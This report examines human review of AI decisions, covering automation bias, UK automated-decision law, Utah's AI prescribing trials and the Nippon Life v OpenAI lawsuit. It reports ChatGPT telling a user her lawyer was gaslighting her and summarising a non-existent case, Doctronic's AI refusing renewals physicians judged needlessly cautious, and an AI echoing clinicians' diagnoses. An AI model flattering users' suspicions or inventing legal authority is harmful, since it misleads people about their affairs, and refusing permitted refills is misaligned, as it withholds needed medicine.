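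Mistakes also become harder to spot as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in cluttered images, as baggage screeners do. People missed about 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. Some failures are also invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time, because a single missed case does not show how often the machine misses them. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before an outside test found that it missed two thirds of cases.

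Finally, people who rely on a machine may lose the skill they need to check it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months after.

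A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it, but the study had no comparison group. The patients or the season may have differed, or doctors may have sent the more suspicious cases to the room with the AI. If the AI did cause the fall, the reason could be a change of habit that would reverse once the AI was removed, rather than a lasting loss of skill. In a separate trial of 685 patients, using AI raised such doctors' detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

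### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

If people are poor reviewers, a rule that requires review could do more harm than having no such rule. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart.

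Green's main concern is that requiring human oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can point to the person who makes the final decision instead of defending the algorithm itself. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the person who signed, in the position Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring the agency first to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to examine both.

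The dermatology figures partly support Green. The physicians resisted wrong advice about two thirds of the time, so their review was useful, but they resisted it much less often when it came with a convincing source. Green's point about legitimacy holds against a rule that requires only a signature. The FRC, however, expects audit firms to test a tool before relying on it, so the auditor's signature does not replace evidence about the tool.

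### Four ways to improve review

Green's opponents can reply that these failures come from badly designed review. One proposal is to have the professional record her own opinion before she sees the machine's, which ensures that she thinks about the case and reveals every disagreement. But the physicians in the dermatology study did this and still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the system's wrong answer.

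Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's diagnosis before or after making their own, using 82 difficult hormone disorders. Five junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while three other junior specialists and three trainees saw the AI's from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 47.6% to 56.1% for the first group and 45.1% to 62.2% for the second. Surprisingly, the specialists who diagnosed first agreed more closely with the AI in the end. Their final diagnoses correlated with the AI's at 0.72 to 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who saw its answer from the start. The groups were small and contained different people, so this doesn't prove that forming an opinion first makes doctors less independent,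 but it gives no sign that doing so protects their independence.

The AI needs to be independent too. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a sample of 58 cases from Everett's trial. The AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first. It had been instructed to reason independently. A second opinion that repeats the doctor's can't catch her mistakes, so software should produce its answer without seeing hers.

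It is more promising to have the machine check the professional. At clinics in Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult reviews clinicians' decisions during the visit and flags possible errors, which the clinician may correct or ignore. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that physicians who rated the records found 12.7% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.26), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Clinicians also keep exercising their own judgement, because they still make every decision first. But this arrangement saves them no time, and saving time is the main reason many firms buy AI.

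Planting errors can help when real ones are rare. Airports add images of fake weapons to real X-ray scans so that screeners see threats more often and managers can measure how many they catch. A clinic could do the same with wrong doses, provided that the software blocked any the doctor approved from reaching a pharmacy. If the dosing tool were wrong in one in a hundred prescription renewals, a doctor would see too few errors to know how well she was catching them. Three planted errors a week would give her about 150 tests a year, enough to estimate her detection rate to within about eight percentage points. However, the method can test only for mistakes that somebody has thought to plant, and doctors might resent it.

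Under selective review, professionals check only the cases where their time is most useful. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. His team had tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays and found no average improvement with AI, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists had given its output too little weight. AI assistance helped when the AI was confident and the radiologists were not, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

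The dermatology results suggest how answers might be selected for review. Of 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, the system was right on 92.9% of those with a supportive citation and 65.8% of those without, which is about 11 mistakes among 154 answers with support and 13 among 38 without. If a doctor reviewed only the unsupported fifth, she would see more than half of the mistakes, in the situation where physicians were best at resisting wrong advice. The other 11 or so would go unreviewed, and someone would first have to judge whether the citations supported the answers.

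The best evidence for selective review comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. It assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI, which scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Sánchez reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which can indicate that readers missed something, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports varying the amount of review rather than dropping it for easy cases.

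*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues against dropping professional review, because if machines take the routine cases, clinicians will be left with only the hardest ones and will lose the skill that routine work maintains. This is an argument rather than a finding, and a clinic could address the concern by giving its doctors a regular share of ordinary cases to handle without the machine.

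The simplest proposal is a minimum review time, which would stop a doctor from approving sixty drafts in ten minutes, or an insurer's doctor from signing denials within seconds. Buçinca and colleagues tested a related idea on lay people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People who had to wait for the AI's advice, ask for it or decide first relied less on wrong advice than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, but they also liked these designs less. A delay gives doctors time to think, but they could spend it answering email. A minimum time is better at exposing a clinic that has allowed no time for review than at improving the review itself.

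### The line between review and a rubber stamp in UK data law

UK data law has to distinguish real review from a formality. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the rules apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person and took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

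The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data law, explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement must be active and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the result
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
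- consider the relevant data behind the decision

The professional should check every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what she did. Spot-checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the decisions that nobody checks.

A doctor who really examines a renewal passes this test, but one who approves sixty drafts in ten minutes almost certainly fails it, even if she signs them all. Under selective review, the renewals that nobody sees count as solely automated, so a clinic would need the patients' consent or another legal basis, and would have to have the safeguards in place. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, from intervention, which a person can ask for afterwards. A doctor who looks through the week's renewals on Friday is therefore too late to be involved, and a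 patient's right to ask for human intervention doesn't stop the original decision from counting as solely automated.

The law covers less than the professions' own rules because it applies only to decisions about people. It does not cover an auditor who lets software choose which contracts to test. The details may also change. The consultation closed in May, and final guidance should follow later in 2026, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. Ministers can also define by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. The ICO acknowledges in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations currently apply the idea inconsistently.

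A deeper weakness is that the test assesses how someone reviews, not how well. The physicians in the dermatology study had training, time, authority and the sources in front of them, so they would probably have passed, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed to have support. The ICO could also ask for figures. In 2019 it warned that human involvement may not count as meaningful if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). But the agreement rate alone would be misleading, since it also rises when the software is good. A regulator would need to know how often reviewers were right when they disagreed.

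### A trial of review in ordinary practice

Researchers could test whether review catches the software's mistakes by storing its draft and the doctor's final decision for each apixaban renewal. Experts with access to the full record, and to what happened to the patient later, would judge both without knowing which was which. If the final decisions were better than the drafts, review would be worth the effort. The experts could score the drafts as they stood, so nobody would have to let the software act alone. Unlike an exam, this comparison would also give doctors credit for what they learned from the patient.

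The researchers could compare designs by randomly assigning practices to ordinary sign-off, an independent first opinion, seeded errors or selective review. They could also calculate adoption and resistance rates in the practices that record a first opinion. Chanda and colleagues propose another experiment that would separately vary whether the advice is correct and whether the citation supports it, to test whether citations themselves cause the deference. Doctors should also do some cases unaided every few months, alongside colleagues who don't use the AI, to reveal any loss of skill.

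The trial would be large but possible. To distinguish a resistance rate of 65% from one of 80%, each group would need about 135 cases in which only the doctor was right. If one in a hundred renewals were such a case, each group would need about 13,500 renewals. A practice handling sixty a day would process that many in a year. Many practices would have to share the work, because doctors differ so much. The experts would also have to weigh each mistake by the harm it could do.

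## Utah's trials of prescribing by AI

In a trial like that, doctors would still make every final decision, but Utah plans to let AI prescribe without a doctor's prior approval. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions, and in October a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to write first prescriptions for acne. In both trials, doctors start by approving every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. If the trials go well, doctors will eventually check only a sample afterwards, and the state will have delegated a reserved act to software.

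### Who suspended which rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends some rules for a company so that it can try its product under supervision. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

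Doctronic's agreement dates from October 2025. All three parties signed it, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as the software only renews prescriptions in the agreed way. The agreement also relaxes some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them, but Doctronic must log the software's decisions.

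Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and under one clause the division will not discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is being named on it. This is partly fair, because she didn't control the decision, and it keeps her out of Elish's moral crumple zone. But a doctor's signature protects patients largely because she can lose her licence over it. Under this clause, she could be the named prescriber on thousands of renewals, read none of them and face no discipline for it. According to the office's FAQ, the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the clause.

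A patient who is harmed can still sue, because the agreement suspends only the state's own enforcement. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the two state bodies. But the company's terms of service tried to limit what a patient could recover by stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", as quoted in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against mistakes by the AI or set aside their own money.

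Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). It is still unclear whether the company is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts haven't settled this, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

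The patient opens a free account, proves his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines, for a newer prescription. The patient answers questions about why he takes the drug, whether it is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests he should have had. If his answers fit the guidelines, the software approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The pharmacist sees from a label that the renewal came from an AI system.

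The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It refers complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for one at any time. Under the original agreement, physicians would approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and review them afterwards for the next 1,000. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

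The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The office's memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but apixaban is on it.

Suppose a man like the one in the apixaban case used Doctronic. Surescripts shows that he has collected his tablets on time. He reports no bleeding and no new medicines, and says truthfully that he had his blood test last month. He doesn't know that it showed his kidneys getting worse. Surescripts doesn't hold laboratory results, so nothing prompts the software to stop, and he gets 90 more days of tablets without anyone reconsidering the dose.

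The memo acknowledges this weakness. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply limited to 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 to check the kidneys, and a review twice a year. It would also require current laboratory results on file. These steps would probably protect the man. The office's published list of changes to the contract doesn't include them, although the office can impose safeguards without amending the contract.

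The office also considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. It decided against this because patients without a regular doctor might have no record to get, and by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

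The memo defends this by comparing the software with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue, often without looking closely at recent tests. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists can use the dispensing record alone to supply either 30 days of a medicine or the quantity last dispensed. The comparison is fair, because real renewals are often less careful than ideal ones. But an emergency refill only covers the patient until someone can reach their doctor, while a Doctronic renewal replaces the doctor's decision. The memo concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

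### The medical board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April 2026, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

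The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also complained that the board should have discussed its letter in a public meeting. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the programme.

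A physician's approval of every renewal makes only the first stage safer. In the later stages, the state relied on the software's questions and its referrals to physicians, with reviews soon after each renewal and eventually only random checks. A mistake could therefore reach the patient before a doctor saw it. The board described how doctors should handle refills but gave no evidence that they usually handle them that way.

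The two sides have since formed a working group. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. It now requires physicians to approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can leave the first stage. Previously, 250 in total were enough. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, they would have left the first stage under the old rule after physicians had approved about five prescriptions for them. The new rule is much better, but the original list puts apixaban, a blood thinner, in the same class as aspirin. If the groups follow those classes, aspirin could account for most of the 250 approvals.

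### Doctronic's results so far

In May the state published figures for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. The AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who reviewed those proposals agreed with 91% of them. It declined the other 28%. Where it did so for clinical reasons, physicians thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time. If all of the 28% were clinical, 100 requests would divide like this:

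| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal | 65 or 66 | 6 or 7 |
| AI declined to renew | about 19 | about 9 |

The six or seven renewals matter most for safety, because in the later stages the software would have sent them to a pharmacy. The physicians had asked for more information about them, which doesn't necessarily mean they had found a mistake. A second physician then looked at these cases and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. Including those cases, at least one physician approved 97% of the AI's proposals, leaving about two in every 100 requests that neither approved.

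The 97% figure makes the AI look better because only the rejected renewals got a second opinion. If the second physician had also reviewed the 91% that the first approved, and rejected one in 20 of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the AI's proposals. They also relied on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important.

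The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, says the company can adjust the system to refuse fewer patients. That would help some of the nine who were refused unnecessarily, but it could also add to the six or seven doubtful renewals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing at most a minor to moderate risk. These results are encouraging for the AI and physicians working together, but they don't show how patients would have fared without the physicians. Outside testers also found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet,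 because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

Doctronic's main evidence before the trial was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which supported the board's call for a halt, objects that such studies took place in very different settings. In the live trial, physicians questioned 9% of the proposed renewals, which gives some support to that objection.

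### First prescriptions for acne

Patients using Nolla scan their faces and answer questions about their health. The software then scores the acne from clear to severe and picks a treatment. This task is harder than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already decided that the drug suits the patient, but the drugs are much less dangerous. Nolla's software can prescribe only eight creams and gels, and HealthDay lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects.

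The software doesn't prescribe if it finds what the office calls a hard stop, such as pregnancy, breastfeeding, severe acne or being under 18. It relies on the patient's answers to identify some of these, so it could follow its rules and still prescribe to a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

Two Utah physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. To move past this stage, the software must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. For the next 400 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review them every week. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. After a serious adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having physicians approve every prescription.

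The board's protest seems to have made a difference. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That gives the state an independent source of information, whereas with Doctronic it relied at first on the company's own doctors.

### What the approval stages can prove

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set different standards for different companies. It requires more of Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, than of Nolla. Doctronic's published agreement lists rates to measure but sets no targets for them.

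| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve in advance | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Physicians review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Next 400 patients |
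| Physicians check a sample | 5% to 10% a month | Random sample each month | At least 10% a month |

A hundred patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the software agrees with the physicians in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. Software with a true rate of 93% would pass the 95% test about 29% of the time, and software with a true rate of 95% would fail it about 38% of the time. The office says the test covers hundreds of cases, which would make it more reliable, but the first stage has only 100 patients.

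The rule about hard stops is weaker than it looks because it may rest on only a few patients. Suppose ten of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the software, and it stops for all ten. Software that missed a quarter of such conditions would still stop for all ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10). The state could test the software more thoroughly, without putting anyone at risk, by running it on several hundred invented patients who each have a hard stop.

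Rare harms are harder still to rule out. If *n* patients use the software and none is seriously harmed, the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with that result is the *p* that solves:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The answer is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. If Nolla's first 500 patients had no serious harms, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 serious harms in every 10,000 patients. Acne creams are very unlikely to cause serious harm that often, but we know this from long experience with the creams, not from the trial. For a blood thinner, where mistakes can be fatal, 500 patients without serious harm would be far from enough evidence.

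The last stage relies on physicians noticing problems in a sample. If one prescription in 500 is seriously wrong, a sample of 100 has only about an 18% chance of including one (1 − 0.998^100). The reviewer must also recognise it. If she catches 65% of such mistakes, about the rate at which the physicians using CORA resisted wrong advice, the chance of finding one falls to about 12%. With 1,000 prescriptions a month and a 10% sample, a year of checks would have about a 91% chance of including at least one serious mistake, but about 24 patients would have received a seriously wrong prescription over that year.

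A larger random sample would help only in proportion to its size. Checking the riskiest prescriptions first, such as those for patients who take several other medicines, would be more efficient. Nolla also asks patients every week how they are doing, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. These check-ins should reveal irritated skin quickly, but not harms that patients can't notice.

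### Agreement with doctors and harm to patients

An agreement rate, even one measured perfectly, does not show what happens to patients. Suppose 100 people ask Doctronic to renew apixaban, and three of them have failing kidneys that neither the software nor the reviewing physician knows about. If both approve all 100 renewals, the agreement rate is 100%, even though three people may be taking the wrong dose.

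The agreement rate also gives every disagreement equal weight, whether it concerns a moisturising gel or a drug that could cause a bleed. Software that disagreed with doctors in five harmless cases would score worse than software that disagreed in one dangerous case. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may accept it because of automation bias, which would raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer.

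Doctors also disagree with each other, as Doctronic's second reviewers did with its first. If two careful doctors would agree on only 95% of cases, but each agreed with the software on 98%, they would probably be deferring to it. And if the software were better than the doctors, it would be marked down for decisions it got right and they got wrong. Legion's higher threshold may therefore only look stricter, unless its reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

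The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, raised a similar objection in a letter to the board. It wants independent researchers to find out whether the software misses significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or works less well for some groups of patients. It asked the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until such evidence exists.

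### Who would benefit

Utah's strongest argument is that people go without medicines they need. All but five of its counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office's memo cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion. Software that responds to patients at any hour, in their own language, could prevent some of this harm.

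It is unclear how much renewal software helps patients keep taking their medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of missed medication to difficulties in getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who can't afford the medicine. Other patients forget their tablets or stop because of side effects. The software mainly helps people who would otherwise have run out, and the trial has not yet produced a count of them.

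Nolla's case rests more on price. Its app costs about $5 a month, or $60 a year, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Its custom-mixed medicines cost about $50 a month more, so a fair comparison would also include what a dermatologist's patient pays for medicine. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the app could also leave dermatologists more time for melanoma. But a $5 subscription can hardly cover the cost of having two physicians review each prescription, so the low price probably depends on reaching the later stages. This gives the company a strong reason to want to pass, which makes it important for the board to choose the reviewer.

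John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), told the Los Angeles Times that AI that practises medicine by itself should have to meet very high standards, and that he doubts it can. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians' organisations including the AMA are also concerned that the AI lacks the patient's full clinical context and isn't accountable for its decisions. The apixaban example supports the first concern, and the clause protecting named prescribers supports the second. Neither concern is a reason to stop AI from prescribing acne creams if physicians are available when something goes wrong.

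Most clinicians in one survey did not support letting AI prescribe without a clinician's approval, even for low-risk refills. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe. For patients without complex illnesses, 23.5% supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval. At most about 5% supported it for new prescriptions, even of low-risk drugs. The respondents may not be typical, because the survey went out through email lists, and they have a professional interest in the answer. The survey also measures what clinicians accept rather than what is safe.

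### The FDA, Congress and proposals to license software

Utah can suspend only its own rules, not the FDA's. LaRocco and colleagues describe guidance from January 2026 that brings autonomous agents under FDA regulation, and note that the agency has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. Yet according to Dinsmore, a law firm, the FDA declined to comment on the Utah trial because it considered the matter outside its authority. Doctronic's executives told the Associated Press that they regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

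Utah has suspended the requirement for a practitioner's licence, and if the FDA does not regulate the software as a device, it needs no federal clearance either. The sandbox agreement is then the main check before patients use the software, and a small state office has to do work that normally falls to a licensing board and a federal agency.

H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress as the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state and the FDA authorise it. The bill would settle whether software can be a prescriber, but someone would still have to decide how good the software must be and who is liable when it is wrong.

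ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and that Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. A licence would differ from Utah's waiver, which covers one company and one product for a limited time and which the office can cancel for any reason. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He isn't against AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

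To write a licensing law, legislators would at least have to set an entry standard and decide who can suspend the software. They should also decide whether an updated model needs a new licence.

### Results that would justify wider use

Utah could start by having independent doctors do a blind review, with the full medical record, of a random sample of the renewals physicians are already approving. The case for moving to the second stage would be much stronger if they found few dangerous renewals that Doctronic's own physicians had missed, but if they found many, the physicians' agreement with the AI would not be evidence that it was safe.

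The state should then compare the software with ordinary care. It could take willing patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, randomly assign them to Doctronic or the usual route, and follow both groups for a year. It would need to count days without medicine, hospital admissions and illnesses that someone should have noticed at the renewal. The state should include patients without a doctor, since they have the most to gain, and report their results separately.

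Such a trial would have to be much larger than Doctronic's first two stages. If ordinary renewals led to serious harm in one patient in 500 and the software doubled that rate, researchers would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To show that serious harm was rarer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 patients without a single case.

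The standard should depend on the drug. For Nolla's creams, it would probably be enough to show that a few thousand patients had been treated without serious harm, that the hard stops had been tested, and that acne cleared as often as under a doctor's care. For apixaban, the software should also have access to current kidney results, and tests should show that it responds to them. Until then, a physician who has seen those results should approve each renewal.

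## Advice with no professional involved: chatbots, insurers and licensing law

Utah had to suspend its licensing rules before Doctronic's software could renew a prescription. General-purpose chatbots have no such waiver, yet people ask them which medicine to stop taking and which papers to file in court. A medical board or bar association can do little about the answers, because it governs its own members and none of them gave the advice. The ban on practising without a licence, which legislators wrote with people in mind, applies instead, along with ordinary product and consumer protection law.

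### General information and personal advice

In American law, as Escher and colleagues explain, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's case. A neighbour may tell a woman that courts seldom reopen a case after the parties have settled. If he tells her that her settlement is an exception and drafts the motion to reopen her case, he is practising law without a licence. The test is usually what someone does for her, and it applies equally to a person, a book or a chatbot.

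General legal information was easier to separate from legal advice in books, because the reader had to work out how the general rule applied to her. A chatbot user describes her situation in the question, so a useful answer almost has to apply the law to it. If the chatbot gave only general information, she would still have to apply the law herself, which is the hardest step.

States have not always restricted legal work. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing rule protected the litigant from unskilled "pretenders". Later in the century, companies that did legal work without lawyers also began to compete with them.

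Both motives are still visible. Escher and colleagues cite research in which lawyers made more of the complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers did, and most enforcement officials knew of few serious injuries in a given year. Complaints are a poor measure of harm, because someone deported after missing a deadline is unlikely to write to a state bar, so these findings don't establish that unlicensed advice does little harm.

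### Quicken Family Lawyer

Courts considered whether software can practise law long before chatbots existed. Quicken Family Lawyer was a program that asked users questions and produced documents such as wills. In 1999 a federal district court in Texas found that it practised law, and banned it. The state legislature responded by changing the statute so that software does not count as practising law if it carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. An appeals court then lifted the ban.

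The Texas solution kept a cheap product on sale, and its risks were limited because the program had a fixed set of forms, which a lawyer could check before it went on sale. A chatbot writes a new document each time, so nobody can check them all in advance, but its maker could argue that the same exemption covers it. The disclaimer also does not improve the will, and a buyer who reads that she should ask a lawyer may have bought the program to avoid doing so.

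### Nippon Life v OpenAI

The leading current case began in March 2026, when an American insurer sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago. Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a claim for disability benefits in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue over it again. A year later she had second thoughts, but her lawyer told her that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case.

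The judge refused the motion within weeks. Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and similar requests, along with 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One of her filings cited a case that does not exist. When the insurer's lawyers asked ChatGPT about that case, it produced a summary.

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It relies on an Illinois Supreme Court definition of legal practice that covers the preparation of court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

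OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" (quoted by Escher and colleagues) and so can't practise law under the statute. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. Nippon Life replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. The case was still pending in October 2026.

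Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while describing it as a predictor of words that can't know or intend anything. The two positions are compatible, because a legal textbook is also useful without knowing anything. OpenAI's position is weaker on the word "person", because a company is a legal person. A 1917 Illinois statute specifically bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers it the obvious law to use, but Nippon Life sued under an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals. If OpenAI wins, the court may therefore leave open whether a company can practise law through its software.

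The insurer's own account also weakens the claim that ChatGPT induced the breach. According to the insurer, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and four days later he gave the answer that she showed to ChatGPT. The chatbot may only have made it much easier for her to carry out a bad idea she already had.

### If software cannot practise law

If the court accepts that a tool can't practise law, a company could use one to give millions of people the same advice that it would be illegal for Dela Torre's friend to give her. The company would take on lawyers' duties, their regulator and the cost of insuring them only if it hired lawyers to approve each answer. The law would therefore give companies an incentive to remove lawyers, even where their review made the advice better.

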